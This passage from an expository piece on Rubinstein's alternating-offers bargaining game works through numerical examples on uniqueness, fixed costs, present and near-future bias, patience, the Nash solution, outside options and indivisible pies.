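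This doesn't work with two players because there is only one responder. Even the whole pie in the next round is worth only δ to her now. The proposer can offer her a little more than δ and keep almost 1 − δ, so no threat can leave him with nothing. The Shaked–Sutton inequalities start from that small guaranteed share and lead to the exact split.

### Rubinstein's own proof

Rubinstein's proof does not use highest and lowest payoffs, and it is harder to follow than proofs that do. According to Rasmusen (2001), this is because Rubinstein wanted a result for every kind of impatience that meets his five assumptions, while most later models use only discount factors or a fixed cost per round, for which simpler proofs are enough.

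Rubinstein let A be the set of splits that could result from a perfect equilibrium when player 1 moves first, and B the set when player 2 moves first. He then asked what each set must contain to make the players' refusals credible. Suppose that a split in A gives player 1 a share of 0.7. If he asked for 0.75 instead, player 2 would have to refuse, because otherwise he would always ask for 0.75. She refuses only if she expects something better from waiting, so B must contain a split that she would rather have a round later than accept 0.25 now. Player 1 must likewise be able to refuse if player 2 turns down his offer and asks for too much, so A must contain a split that he would rather wait a round for than accept what she offers.

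Next, Rubinstein looked for pairs of splits that satisfy the two indifference conditions, stated in terms of preferences instead of discount factors. Continuity guarantees at least one such pair. He showed that each pair gives an equilibrium, so its splits belong to A and B. He then supposed that A also contained splits that gave player 1 more than any of these pairs did. The requirements for credible refusals would then force A to contain a split that gives player 1 more than A's upper limit, a contradiction. This is the same argument as the climb from 0.814 to 0.853 and beyond, but it doesn't depend on a particular formula for impatience. A similar argument rules out splits that give player 1 less than any of the pairs do.

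For example, suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.9, but player 1 values a share by its size and player 2 values it by its square root. The indifference conditions become √(1 − x) = 0.9√y and 1 − y = 0.9x, and their only solution gives player 1 a share of 0.701 when he moves first. He would get 0.526 if player 2 also valued a share by its size. Binmore and colleagues show that the Shaked–Sutton proof also works in such cases as long as the two conditions have a single solution.

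Rubinstein's fifth assumption, that larger shares need more compensation for delay, guarantees a single solution. To see this on a graph, plot player 1's share when he proposes on the horizontal axis and his share when player 2 proposes on the vertical axis. Each condition is then a line. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the lines have slopes of 0.9 and 1.25, so they cross only once. If each player instead pays a fixed cost per round, both lines have a slope of 1. When the two costs are equal, the lines overlap along a segment, and every point on it is an equilibrium. Rubinstein's proof covers this case too.

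## Why does impatience lead to agreement at once, and does every kind of impatience do so?

The uniqueness proof shows that the players agree in round 1 but gives little sense of why. A shorter argument explains this better and helps us find cases in which they might not agree immediately.

Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.9 and expect to split the pie evenly in round 2. That deal is worth 0.45 to each of them in round 1. The argument that they won't wait for it has three premises.

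1. Delay destroys value. The two payoffs add up to 0.9, so waiting costs the players a tenth of the pie between them. Any split in round 1 that gives each of them more than 0.45 is better for both.
2. The proposer can keep what an earlier deal saves. Player 2 accepts any offer above her continuation value. If that is 0.45, player 1 can offer her 0.46 and keep 0.54.
3. The responder can't credibly hold out for more than her continuation value, and a better offer doesn't raise it. If player 2 turns down 0.46, she still gets only the even split in round 2.

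So player 1 offers 0.46, and the players never reach the even split in round 2. The same reasoning rules out a deal in round 50, because the proposer in round 49 would make an acceptable offer first.

The first premise establishes that a better deal exists, but not that rational players will reach it. One player has to propose it and the other has to accept it, and player 2's reply depends on what she expects after a refusal. Suppose that an offer of 0.46 made her expect 0.8 in the next round. That is worth 0.72 to her now, so she would refuse, and player 1 might do better to offer her nothing and wait for the even split.

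With constant discount factors, her expectations can't shift like this, because she has only one possible equilibrium payoff after she refuses. The third premise therefore depends on the uniqueness proof. If the game after a refusal has several equilibria, an offer can affect which one the players move to, and both players may lose from a delay that neither can prevent.

### A fixed cost per round

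Rubinstein also solved the game for players who pay a fixed cost c per round, such as a lawyer's fee. A share x that arrives after t rejections is worth x − ct. Let player 1's cost be c1 and player 2's c2, and let player 1 move first. If c1 is smaller than c2, player 1 gets the whole pie. If c1 is larger, he gets only c2. If the costs are equal, he can get any share from c1 up to the whole pie.

Suppose each round of delay costs player 1 0.05 of the pie and player 2 0.10. Player 1 demands the whole pie and player 2 accepts. If she refused, she would have to offer him 0.95 in round 2, because he could reject anything less and demand the whole pie in round 3, at a cost of 0.05. That would leave her 0.05, which is less than the 0.10 she lost by waiting, so she is better off accepting nothing now.

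If the costs are the other way round, player 2 can get the whole pie by waiting until round 2, which is worth 0.95 to her now. Player 1 offers her 0.95 and keeps 0.05, the amount a refusal would cost her. His own cost doesn't affect his share as long as it is the larger one. He would keep 0.05 whether a round cost him 0.06 or 0.6.

Rasmusen works backwards from an arbitrary split to show why a small difference in cost decides who gets the whole pie. Suppose that player 1, whose cost is again 0.05, would keep half the pie if he made the offer in some distant round. One round earlier, player 2 has to leave him 0.45, so she keeps 0.55. One round before that, he has to leave her 0.45, so he keeps 0.55. Going back two rounds raises his share by 0.05, the difference between the two costs, so going back twenty rounds raises it from half the pie to all of it.

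If the costs were 0.05 and 0.051, each step would add only 0.001, and he would need 500 steps. But the game has no last round, so there is always room for another step. The players only have to think these rounds through. Playing them would cost each player about 50 pies.

Discount factors don't produce this slide, because a player with a smaller share loses less by waiting. As player 2's share shrinks, she becomes tougher and player 1 becomes softer, until the two effects balance. A fixed cost stays the same however small the share, so the slide continues until one player has nearly everything. It is hard to believe that a lawyer who charges 2 per cent less could be worth the whole pie to a client, which is a good reason to be wary of the fixed-cost model.

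### When the costs are equal

If both players lose a fixed 0.05 of the pie with each round of delay, reasoning back two rounds from a guess about player 1's share returns the same share. For example, a guess of 0.8 leads back to 0.8. Every share from 0.05 to 1 is therefore an equilibrium share for player 1 when he moves first.

The players may also agree late. Suppose that player 1 opens by demanding the whole pie. Player 2 refuses and proposes an even split in round 2, which player 1 accepts. Each ends up with 0.45 after costs, so the delay wastes a tenth of the pie. Both would do better if player 1 offered her 0.47 in round 1 and kept 0.53. But suppose that, if he offers her anything and she refuses, they switch to the equilibrium in which she takes the whole pie in round 2. That is worth 0.95 to her, so she would turn down 0.47. To get a deal in round 1, he would have to offer her 0.95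 and keep 0.05. He does better to demand the whole pie, be refused, and get 0.45.

The first premise of the argument for a quick deal is true, since both players know that waiting is wasteful. The third premise is false, because a reasonable offer raises player 2's continuation value from 0.45 to 0.95. Her threat to reject the offer is credible because taking the whole pie in round 2 is also part of an equilibrium.

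Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2017), in *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, worked out how long such delays can last. If both players have the same waiting cost c, they can agree late in equilibrium when c is at most one-third, and the largest possible number of rejections is (1 − c)/(2c), rounded down. With c = 0.05, that is nine rejections, after which player 1's share is between 0.5 and 0.55 and the players' combined waiting costs equal 90 per cent of the pie. With c = 0.01, they can reject 49 offers, and their combined costs reach 98 per cent of the pie.

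Delay can arise in the same way among players whose costs don't have to match. The equal-cost case therefore can't be dismissed just because two costs are never exactly equal and the smallest difference brings back a single, immediate outcome.

### When the first round of waiting hurts most

So far, each player's discount factor has been the same for every round of waiting. Suppose instead that player 2 multiplies a share by 0.9 for the first round of waiting and by 0.99 for each round after that. In round 1, she would rather have 0.54 in round 11 than 0.5 in round 10, because she discounts the extra round by only 1 per cent. But when round 10 arrives, the extra round is her first round of waiting, so 0.54 a round later is worth 0.486 and she prefers to take 0.5 at once. Economists call this present bias, and this form of it quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

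Her preferences violate Rubinstein's fourth assumption, stationarity, and so do those of any player whose discount factor depends on how far away the delay is. Such players can disagree with their own later choices. Schweighofer-Kodritsch assumes that both players foresee this in themselves and in each other, and that neither can bind their later self. In his version of equilibrium, no player can gain by changing one action and then following the same strategy as before. If the discount factors are constant, this is the same as subgame-perfect equilibrium.

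The Shaked–Sutton proof fails here because it moves a payoff back one round by multiplying it by the discount factor, which works only if the factor is always the same. Suppose the worst result player 2 could get as proposer in the next round is worth 0.45 to her at that point. It might be a share of 0.45 at once, or a share of 0.5 a round later. When she decides now whether to refuse an offer, the 0.45 is one round away and worth 0.405, while the 0.5 is two rounds away and worth 0.446. So we can't tell what refusing is worth to her without knowing when the deal would come.

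With present bias, though, the uncertainty does no harm. When player 2 considers refusing, she prefers the later deal, so the worst she has to fear is a quick deal on bad terms. Player 1 can't weaken her position with the prospect of a long stalemate. Only the first round of waiting then affects what she will accept, and the argument from highest and lowest payoffs works again.

Schweighofer-Kodritsch proves that the game has one equilibrium, with agreement in round 1, if both players meet two conditions. One is a weak form of present bias, which requires only that players discount no later round of waiting more heavily than the first. Constant discount factors satisfy it as a limiting case. Rubinstein's formula gives the split, using each player's discount factor for the first round of waiting. A player with factors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.99 and so on therefore gets the same share as if her factor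 were always 0.9, despite her greater patience about later rounds. Earlier work on present-biased players assumed stationary strategies, but this result allows strategies that depend on the whole history.

The other condition is that if a player is indifferent between one share now and a larger one next round, she must prefer the immediate share when the same amount is added to both. This holds if she discounts by a factor and values the second half of the pie no more than the first. It fails for players with fixed costs. If each round costs 0.05, a player is indifferent between 0.5 now and 0.55 next round, and also between 0.6 now and 0.65 next round.

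It can also fail for players who discount large amounts less than small ones, as people often seem to do. In one of Schweighofer-Kodritsch's examples, each player's discount factor rises from 0.5 for a tiny share of the pie to 0.99 for all of it. Both players meet the present-bias condition, yet the game has three stationary equilibria, in which the opening proposer gets 0.04, 0.57 or 0.98. A player who expects a large share is patient, and so she gets it. The players can use the extreme equilibria as threats, as they can with equal fixed costs, so they may agree as many as seven rounds late.

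### When a coming delay hurts more than a present one

Suppose a player never minds another five rounds of talks but dreads a sixth. After one round she again doesn't mind five more, so the round she dreads is now one round later. Schweighofer-Kodritsch calls this near-future bias, meaning that the player discounts some round in the near future more heavily than the first.

Dreading a particular date is different. If a tax penalty falls due on 1 March, waiting past that day is costly whether a player thinks about it in January or on the last day of February. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) prove in *Patience Is Power* that the equilibrium is unique however discounting varies over time, provided that each player's preferences are consistent from one round to the next. Uniqueness can fail when a player's view of the same delay changes as it gets closer.

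*On Time-Inconsistency in Bargaining* (Kodritsch, 2012), an earlier version of the same work, gives an example. Player 1 has a constant discount factor of 10/11, and player 2 values a deal one round away at 0.99 of its size. If waiting beyond that round doesn't lower the value further for her, she is present-biased, and the only equilibrium gives her 0.9 of the pie. If instead a deal two or more rounds away is worth nothing to her, there is another equilibrium, in which player 1 demands the whole pie in round 1 and she accepts.

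She accepts because she knows that if she refused, she would not settle in round 2. Settling then would get her at most 0.09, because player 1 would expect to take the whole pie in round 3 if she made him a serious offer. If she demanded everything instead, he would refuse, and she would get 0.9 in round 3. In round 2 that deal would be only one round away, so she would choose to wait for it. But in round 1 it is two rounds away and worth nothing to her. She would like to commit herself in round 1 to settling for 0.09, but she can't.

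The players still agree at once in that example, but they may not in Schweighofer-Kodritsch's simplest case of near-future bias. Suppose both players have a factor of 0.9 for the first round of waiting, but player 1's factor for the second round is 0.45, so a deal two rounds away is worth 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 of its size to him. The game still has the usual stationary equilibrium, in which he keeps 0.526 of the pie in round 1, but it also has the following one.

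Player 1 offers player 2 nothing in round 1, and she refuses. In round 2 she proposes (0.474, 0.526), and he accepts. Discounted to round 1, these shares are worth 0.426 to him and 0.474 to her, so they have again wasted a tenth of the pie.

If he tried to prevent the delay by offering her more than 0.474, she would refuse and propose (0.192, 0.808) in round 2, which he would accept. Her share of that deal is worth 0.727 to her in round 1, so she turns down anything less. He could keep at most 0.273 by settling at once, so he prefers to wait for a deal worth 0.426 to him.

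He would accept as little as 0.192 because, if he refused it, round 3 would repeat round 1. He would make another hopeless offer, and they would agree on (0.474, 0.526) in round 4. In round 2 that deal is two rounds away, so it is worth 0.405 × 0.474 = 0.192 to him. He would much rather settle in round 3 and keep 0.273, which is worth 0.245 to him in round 2. But he knows that in round 3 the later deal will be only one round away and worth 0.426 again, and that he will wait for it.

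Delay in round 1 is therefore possible because the players expect more delay later. Player 1 would delay again in round 3, so his position in round 2 is weak. This lets player 2 refuse a fair offer in round 1, so player 1 doesn't make one.

With a constant discount factor of 0.9, this chain no longer holds. Player 1 would then accept no less than 0.384 in round 2, so player 2 could expect at most 0.616 in that round, which is worth 0.555 to her in round 1. He could offer her 0.555 in round 1 and keep 0.445, which is better for him than waiting.

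Delay is also possible with a much smaller bias than in this example. Any second-round factor up to 0.85 would work, and if the first-round factor is 0.99, a second-round factor of 0.9895 is low enough. Schweighofer-Kodritsch shows that however small the bias is, delay becomes possible if the players lose little enough by waiting a round. The proposer then has little to gain from an immediate deal, so even a mild threat is enough to stop him from seeking one.

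### Rising offers

A player who expects a refusal doesn't have to offer zero. He can offer any amount that the responder likes less than the deal they are heading for, and the upper limit on such offers rises as the deal gets closer. Suppose that both players have a discount factor of 0.99 for every round of waiting except the eleventh, when it is 0.891. In one equilibrium, they agree on an even split in round 5. The offers to the responder in rounds 1 to 5 can be 0, 0.24, 0.37, 0.43 and 0.5. In round 4 the responder turns down 0.43 because half the pie a round later is worth 0.495 to her.

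Neither player learns anything along the way, and both know from the start where they will end up, though to an onlooker this would look like ordinary haggling, with two sides slowly giving ground until they meet in the middle. Schweighofer-Kodritsch proves that if each extra round of waiting makes a deal worth less, the players can reach every delayed equilibrium outcome through concessions that rise in this way. If the usual discount factor is 0.999 and the dreaded round costs a further 0.1 per cent, the players may reject as many as 404 offers and lose a third of the pie's value.

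### How long the present lasts

Whether someone is biased towards the present or the near future can depend on how quickly the players exchange offers. Suppose that player 2 discounts anything that doesn't happen today by a tenth, but barely discounts delays within the day. If the players make one offer a day, the large discount applies to the first round of waiting, so she is biased towards the present and they agree at once. If they make one an hour, it applies only to the round that runs into tomorrow. She then has a near-future bias, and the game has many equilibria, some with delay.

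We could assume instead that "now" means this very moment, so that she loses a tenth with every refusal, however soon the next offer comes. That restores the single outcome, but as the rounds get shorter, a player with even a slight bias of this kind gets almost nothing against an opponent with a constant discount factor.

The effect of present bias also depends on when the players are paid. If the money arrives a month after they agree, and what they treat as the present is shorter than that, every payoff lies in the future and a quasi-hyperbolic player bargains as if she had no present bias. A union leader who wants her members' approval might show the bias when she bargains in front of them but not behind closed doors, because there the approval comes later.

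Schweighofer-Kodritsch doubts that inconsistent preferences cause much real delay. Present bias has some support from brain research and evolutionary arguments, but he knows of no such support for near-future bias as a lasting trait. His point about the length of a round weakens this argument, however, since a present-biased person who exchanges offers every hour can behave like a near-future-biased one.

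## Who gains from patience, from moving first and from having an alternative?

If both players have constant discount factors, they agree in round 1 and player 1's share is (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2). Only the players' patience and the order of moves affect this share. The table shows how the split changes with player 1's discount factor when player 2's is fixed at 0.9.

| Player 1's discount factor | Player 1's share | Player 2's share |
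|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.818 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.643 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| 0.95 | 0.690 | 0.310 |
| 0.99 | 0.917 | 0.083 |

Player 1's patience matters even in round 1, when player 2 decides whether to wait, because player 2 looks ahead to round 2, when he will decide. If his discount factor is 0.9, she will have to leave him 0.474 in round 2 and can keep 0.526, which is worth 0.474 to her now. If it is 0.95, she will have to leave him 0.655 and can keep only 0.345, which is worth 0.310 to her now. He can therefore offer her less in round 1, although her own discount factor is 0.9 in both cases.

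Osborne points out that a player's share approaches the whole pie as his discount factor approaches 1 and the other player's stays the same. He doesn't gain if both become more patient together. Two players who each have a discount factor of 0.99 split the pie almost evenly. Binmore and colleagues report that being more patient never hurts a player in Rubinstein's model, even if a discount factor and the size of a share don't fully describe his preferences. They count one player as at least as patient as another if he chooses a share now over a later one only when the other would too.

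### What the first move is worth

If the players are equally patient, the proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) and the responder δ/(1 + δ).

| Discount factor of both players | Proposer | Responder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | 0.005 |

As in the game with a deadline, each proposer can claim the amount that a rejection would destroy. With a discount factor of 0.9, that amount is 0.1 of the pie in round 1, 0.09 in round 2, 0.081 in round 3 and so on forever. Each amount player 1 claims is slightly larger than the one player 2 claims next, so player 1's total is slightly larger too.

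If the players differ in patience, the less patient one gains proportionally more by moving first. A player's share as responder is his share as proposer multiplied by his own discount factor. With discount factors of 0.9 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2, moving second instead of first reduces player 1's share by a tenth and player 2's by a fifth.

### Shorter rounds

A discount factor depends on how fast a delayed share loses value to a player and on how long a round lasts. To separate the two, let r be a player's discount rate per year and Δ the length of a round in years, so that δ = exp(−rΔ). At a rate of 10 per cent, δ is 0.905 if a round lasts a year and 0.992 if it lasts a month. Player 1's share when he moves first becomes

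x = (1 − exp(−r2Δ)) / (1 − exp(−(r1 + r2)Δ)).

When Δ is small, 1 − exp(−rΔ) is very nearly rΔ. The top of the fraction is then about r2Δ and the bottom about (r1 + r2)Δ. The Δ cancels, and the share approaches

r2 / (r1 + r2).

If player 1's discount rate is 5 per cent and player 2's is 10 per cent, player 1's limiting share is 0.10/0.15. The more patient player therefore gets two-thirds of the pie.

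| Length of a round | Player 1's share if he moves first | Player 1's share if he moves second |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.683 | 0.650 |
| One month | 0.668 | 0.665 |
| One day | 0.6667 | 0.6666 |

With daily offers, who makes the first one hardly matters, but patience matters just as much. The split depends only on the ratio of the players' discount rates, so rates of 0.05 and 0.1 per cent also give a split of two to one. Players with such low rates would lose almost nothing from a year of stalemate. Real bargainers probably would not notice the difference between the two rates, let alone accept a third of the pie instead of half because of it.

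### The link to Nash's solution

Nash's solution is the deal with the largest product of the two players' gains, and Rubinstein's game approaches it as the rounds become shorter. Yildiz gives a short explanation in *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration*. Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.9, player 1 values a share by its size, and player 2 values it by its square root. Player 1 would propose to keep 0.701 of the pie, and player 2 would propose to leave him 0.631. The product of their payoffs is 0.383 in both cases, because moving from his proposal to hers multiplies his payoff by the discount factor and divides hers by it.

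The product peaks at a split between the two proposals, here at two-thirds for player 1. When δ rises to 0.99, the proposals move to 0.670 and 0.663, and as δ approaches 1 they converge on the peak. If the players' discount rates differ, the same argument works once we raise each player's payoff to the power 1/r, where r is that player's discount rate. With rates of 5 and 10 per cent and payoffs equal to shares, the limiting split maximizes x²⁰(1 − x)¹⁰, which again gives player 1 two-thirds. Economists call this split an asymmetric Nash solution and the two exponents the players' bargaining powers.

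Yildiz uses the equal products to design a deadline that favours neither side. Player 1 makes an offer, and player 2 accepts it or makes a counter-offer. If player 1 rejects the counter-offer, an arbitrator must choose whichever of the two offers has the larger product, which for a simple pie is the one closer to an even split. Suppose δ is 0.9 and player 1 asks for 0.6. Player 2 can refuse and offer him 0.4. The two offers have equal products, and Yildiz assumes that ties go to the later offer, so player 1 would gain nothing by rejecting hers and accepts it. Player 2 then gets 0.6 a round later, which is worth 0.54 to her now, more than the 0.4 he offered. Player 1's best opening demand is 0.526, the same as in the game without a deadline.

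### When talks may collapse

People also settle because they fear that a deal will fall through. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares Rubinstein's impatient players with players who don't mind waiting but know that each refusal may end the talks. Suppose that after every refusal some outside event stops the talks with probability p, leaving the players with payoffs b1 and b2. When player 2 responds to an offer, she compares it with a gamble that gives her b2 with probability p and otherwise what she can expect as the next proposer.

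This game also has a single equilibrium, with agreement in round 1. Osborne solves it for players who care only about the expected size of their share. As p shrinks, each player's share approaches their collapse payoff plus half of what remains of the pie after both collapse payoffs are subtracted. If a collapse would leave player 1 with 0.2 and player 2 with nothing, and p is 0.1, player 1 gets 0.621 when he moves first and 0.579 when he moves second. As p approaches zero, both figures approach 0.6, which is 0.2 plus half of 0.8.

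Each game therefore leads to a Nash solution when the pressure to settle becomes very small, but the two solutions use different disagreement points and different utilities. The disagreement point is what the players get while the talks continue forever if impatience drives them to settle, or what they get after a breakdown if they fear one.

Suppose a worker's output is worth $1,000 a week, and she and the firm can exchange offers quickly. During a strike she gets $200 a week from her union and the firm earns nothing. If the firm closed, she would take another job at $400 a week, and the firm's owners would get nothing. If both sides settle because of the income they lose each week, and they are equally impatient, the wage is $200 plus half of the remaining $800, which is $600. If they hardly mind a few lost weeks but fear that the strike will close the firm, the wage is $400 plus half of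 the remaining $600, which is $700. Anyone who applies Nash's formula to wage talks therefore has to know whether the two sides settle because of lost income or the risk of closure.

A utility function that describes someone's attitude to gambles may also predict the wrong split if the talks are really about delay. A player who values a share by its size and discounts at 5 per cent makes the same choices between shares at different times as one who values it by its square and discounts at 10 per cent. If player 1 discounts at 5 per cent and player 2 at 10 per cent, we can therefore treat them as equally impatient and maximize x²(1 − x), where x is player 1's share. This again gives player 1 two-thirds. But a player who judged gambles by the square of the share would prefer an even chance of the whole pie to a certain 0.7, and nothing about the original player 1 suggests that he would.

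Most talks involve both impatience and a risk of collapse. Binmore and colleagues show how to combine the two, with talks collapsing at a rate of λ a year. If a collapse leaves both players with nothing, their formulas give player 1 a share of (λ + r2)/(2λ + r1 + r2). With discount rates of 5 per cent for player 1 and 10 per cent for player 2, player 1 gets 0.667 if the talks never collapse, 0.571 if λ is 10 per cent and 0.522 if it is 50 per cent. Both players face the same risk of collapse, so the larger it is, the less player 1 gains from being more patient.

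The outcome also depends on what happens when talks break down. In Vidal-Puga (2005), *Reinterpreting the meaning of breakdown*, the last offer becomes final, and the responder can still accept it instead of getting nothing. Suppose talks break down after 5 per cent of refusals. A proposer can then demand the whole pie and hope that the talks end at once. If δ is 0.9, this is worth 0.455 to him, because he will probably have to settle for the responder's share a round later. He does better to make the usual offer and keep 0.526. But if δ is 0.99, demanding everything is worth 0.518 and the usual offer 0.5025. The equilibrium in which every offer is acceptable then disappears, many splits become possible, and the players may agree late.

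### What risk aversion does

A risk-averse player prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. This weakens her when talks may collapse, because refusing an offer is a gamble. Suppose talks collapse after a refusal with probability p = 0.1, leaving both players with nothing, and player 2 values a share by its square root. If she refuses, she has a 90 per cent chance of getting 0.369 of the pie. She would accept as little as 0.299 for certain, whereas a risk-neutral player facing the same gamble would accept no less than 0.332. Player 1 therefore keeps 0.701, compared with 0.526 if neither player were risk-averse.

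*A Note on Risk Aversion in a Perfect Equilibrium Model of Bargaining* (Roth, 1985) proves that a more risk-averse player also does worse in Rubinstein's own game, even though that game contains no gambles. In the square-root example with a discount factor of 0.9, player 2 would accept 0.81 of any share now instead of the whole share next round, because the square root of 0.81 is 0.9. She therefore bargains exactly like a more impatient player who values shares by their size and has a discount factor of 0.81, and the usual formula again gives player 1 a share of 0.701.

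The result depends on which utility function we give the player. If we add 0.1 to the value she puts on every share, she makes the same choices between gambles on any one date, but she becomes more impatient. She would accept 0.392 of the pie today, rather than 0.405, in place of half the pie next round. Kohlscheen and O'Connell, in *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game*, solve the game for a broad family of utility functions and find that risk aversion can raise a player's payoff.

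Risk aversion can also help a player when the deal itself is risky. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) considers agreements that may leave a player worse off than no agreement. Suppose the founder of a company that may fail wants an engineer to leave a safe job. The more the engineer dislikes risk, the more shares he has to offer before she will sign. In Nash's solution, her risk aversion can therefore get her better terms, whereas it would hurt her if they were splitting a sum of money.

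### Having somewhere else to go

The players can't control whether the talks collapse, but a player can also choose to leave. Suppose player 2 can respond to an offer by accepting it, making a counter-offer in the next round, or leaving for an alternative worth v to her, in which case player 1 gets nothing. Economists call this alternative an outside option. If both players have a discount factor of 0.9, she gets 0.474 when she has no alternative.

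If player 2 can get v = 0.4 by leaving, she still gets 0.474 by staying. Player 1 ignores any threat to leave because she would lose by carrying it out. If v is 0.6, he has to offer her 0.6, but no more. If she refused and made the next offer, she would have to offer him 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. She would keep 0.64 a round later, which is worth only 0.576 to her now, so she accepts the 0.6.

The same rule applies to the house whose owner would accept any price above $250,000 and whose buyer would pay up to $300,000. Suppose another buyer has made the owner a firm offer. The table compares the price if she can take that offer at any time with the price if she can take it only after an outside event ends the talks. The players are equally patient in the first case, the rounds are very short, and the risk of a collapse in the second case is very small.

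| Other buyer's offer | Price if the owner can leave at will | Price if she can turn to the offer only after a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| None | $275,000 | $275,000 |
| $260,000 | $275,000 | $280,000 |
| $270,000 | $275,000 | $285,000 |
| $280,000 | $280,000 | $290,000 |
| $290,000 | $290,000 | $295,000 |

A better offer from the other buyer always raises the price in the last column, even if she would never choose it over a deal, because she has less to fear from a collapse and can turn down more offers. If she can leave at will, the other offer matters only when it beats the price she would get without it. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, write that economists have often naively used outside options as disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. Doing so for this owner when she can leave at will would give the prices in the last column instead of the correct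 ones in the middle column. It would also wrongly predict a wage of $700 for the worker on strike if she could quit for a job at $400, which doesn't raise her wage because she already gets $600.

The rule requires that a player can leave only after refusing an offer, so that the other side always has a last chance to keep her. Binmore and colleagues think this describes face-to-face bargaining well. On the telephone, a player can make an offer and hang up as soon as the other side refuses it. The economist Avner Shaked found that the game then has several equilibria, and that the other player believes the threat to hang up in only some of them.

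For example, suppose δ is 0.9 and player 1 can leave for 0.45 whenever player 2 refuses his offer. If he could leave only after refusing hers, this alternative would be too small to matter. Here it may win him the whole pie. In one equilibrium he demands all of it, and she accepts because he would otherwise leave. In another he gets 0.55. Each equilibrium helps sustain the other. He is willing to leave in the first because staying would move the players to the second, in which she offers him half of the pie in round 2. That is worth 0.45 to him now, no more than leaving. Sloof (2004), in *Opting out*, calls the two settings a bazaar and a high-tech market, respectively, and notes that the first proposer should have much more power in the high-tech market.

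The alternative must also have a fixed value. If it is a second buyer with whom the seller would have to bargain, Abreu and Manea need further assumptions to recover the rule. Binmore and colleagues find it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options, though with a model that isn't strictly comparable.

### Is each proposer a temporary monopolist?

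In Rubinstein's game, a player who makes an offer can't be interrupted, and the other player must accept it or lose a round. Smith (1998), in *Rethinking Bargaining Theory*, calls this a temporal monopoly. He admires the idea because it turns an intractable struggle into a series of simple monopolies, but he doubts that it drives real bargaining. If it did, he argues, the two sides would be "tripping over each other for the right to propose", and talks would drag on because everyone was talking. In his view, people often gain by staying silent until the other side makes an offer.

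Binmore and colleagues consider two related complaints, that the first proposer has an unfair advantage and that a player who has just refused an offer has no reason to wait a whole round before making a counteroffer. The usual reply is that offers can follow each other quickly. Very short rounds remove the first proposer's advantage and, in their view, weaken the second complaint.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because fast offers make it unimportant who goes first, but the even split still depends on the players having equal numbers of turns. If rounds last a day and both players discount at 10 per cent a year, each turn as proposer is worth less than 0.0003 of the pie. But there are 365 turns in a year, and each player's share is the sum of what he can claim on his turns. If player 1 makes two offers for every one that player 2 makes, and both have the same discount factor δ, player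 1's share when he makes the first of his two offers is (1 − δ²)/(1 − δ³). This is 0.701 if δ is 0.9, and it approaches two-thirds as the rounds become shorter, because he has twice as many turns as player 2.

A better reply is to let the players choose when to make offers. Smith reports that Perry and Reny, Sákovics, and Stahl studied games in which either player can make an offer at any moment, as long as some fixed time passes between offers. These games lead back to Rubinstein's outcome, so the strict order of turns isn't essential. But the compulsory wait remains, and Smith regards it as the same monopoly on a smaller scale. He writes that if the players can act at any moment and nothing else limits their strategies, any split at any time can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

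Smith instead lets behaviour depend only on what each player currently expects to get. While neither player makes an offer, both lose by waiting, and each would rather the other gave in first. Whoever breaks the silence has to concede the whole gain from ending it, so proposing becomes a disadvantage. The other player may still refuse, and a refused offer raises what she expects from then on. This looks more like ordinary haggling than Rubinstein's model, where the first offer is accepted, but the split is no longer unique. Smith's paper is an early draft, and its claim that such an equilibrium always exists is a conjecture.

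## When can bargaining over a single pie stall or end in many different ways?

If Smith's players can make offers at any moment, almost any split is possible. Other changes to Rubinstein's game have a similar effect, and some of them look harmless. Two players with constant discount factors, who have no near-future bias to make them stall, may still agree late or on any of several splits if the pie comes in coins, if they don't know each other's preferences, or if they can hurt each other between offers. A third player, a binding promise or a poor memory can also upset the result. (So can an agenda, but only when the pie has several categories.)

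### A pie made of coins

Suppose the pie is ten coins that cannot be split, and both players have a discount factor of 0.95. If the coins could be split, player 1 would get 5.13 of them when he moved first. Now suppose that both players always propose three coins for player 1 and seven for player 2, and that each refuses any smaller share for himself.

With whole coins, the next offer below seven is six, and player 2 refuses it because seven coins a round later are worth 6.65 to her now. If the pie were divisible, she would accept any offer above 6.65, so her threat to refuse anything below seven would be empty. Likewise, if player 2 offered player 1 two coins, he would refuse, because the three coins he would get a round later are worth 2.85 to him now. Neither player can gain by deviating after any history, so these strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which they agree on (3,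 7) at once.

The same reasoning works for every split of the ten coins, including those that leave one player with nothing. Van Damme and colleagues prove that it works whenever one coin is worth more than the whole pie loses in value during a round's delay. Here a coin is worth 1 and the loss is at most 0.5. Shorter rounds reduce the loss but don't change the coin's value, so any split is possible if rounds are short enough. If players discount at 10 per cent a year and can't divide a cent, any split of $36.50 is possible with rounds of a day, any split of $876 with rounds of an hour, and any split of about $52,500 with rounds of a minute. Very short rounds are the usual way to remove the first proposer's advantage, but here they also bring back the many possible outcomes that Rubinstein's model had ruled out.

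The players may also agree late because of the same kind of threat that can delay players with equal fixed costs. Suppose they expect to split the coins evenly in round 30. If player 1 offered nine coins in round 1, player 2 would refuse, because they would then switch to the equilibrium that gives her all ten, which are worth 9.5 to her in round 1. Player 1 therefore makes no reasonable offer, although the five coins he gets in round 30 are worth only 1.13 to him in round 1.

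The smallest coin can let bargaining end in many ways only if it is large compared with what a player loses by waiting a round. Van Damme and colleagues show that the gap between a player's best and worst equilibrium payoffs is less than the value of one coin divided by 1 − δ. With a discount factor of 0.95, that limit is 20 coins, which is more than the whole of a ten-coin pie but only 2 per cent of a pie of 1,000 coins. As the coin shrinks further, Rubinstein's split returns. They object that his model includes one tiny influence, the interest lost in a round, but leaves out another, the smallest coin, that can cancel it. They presume that neither would affect real bargainers.

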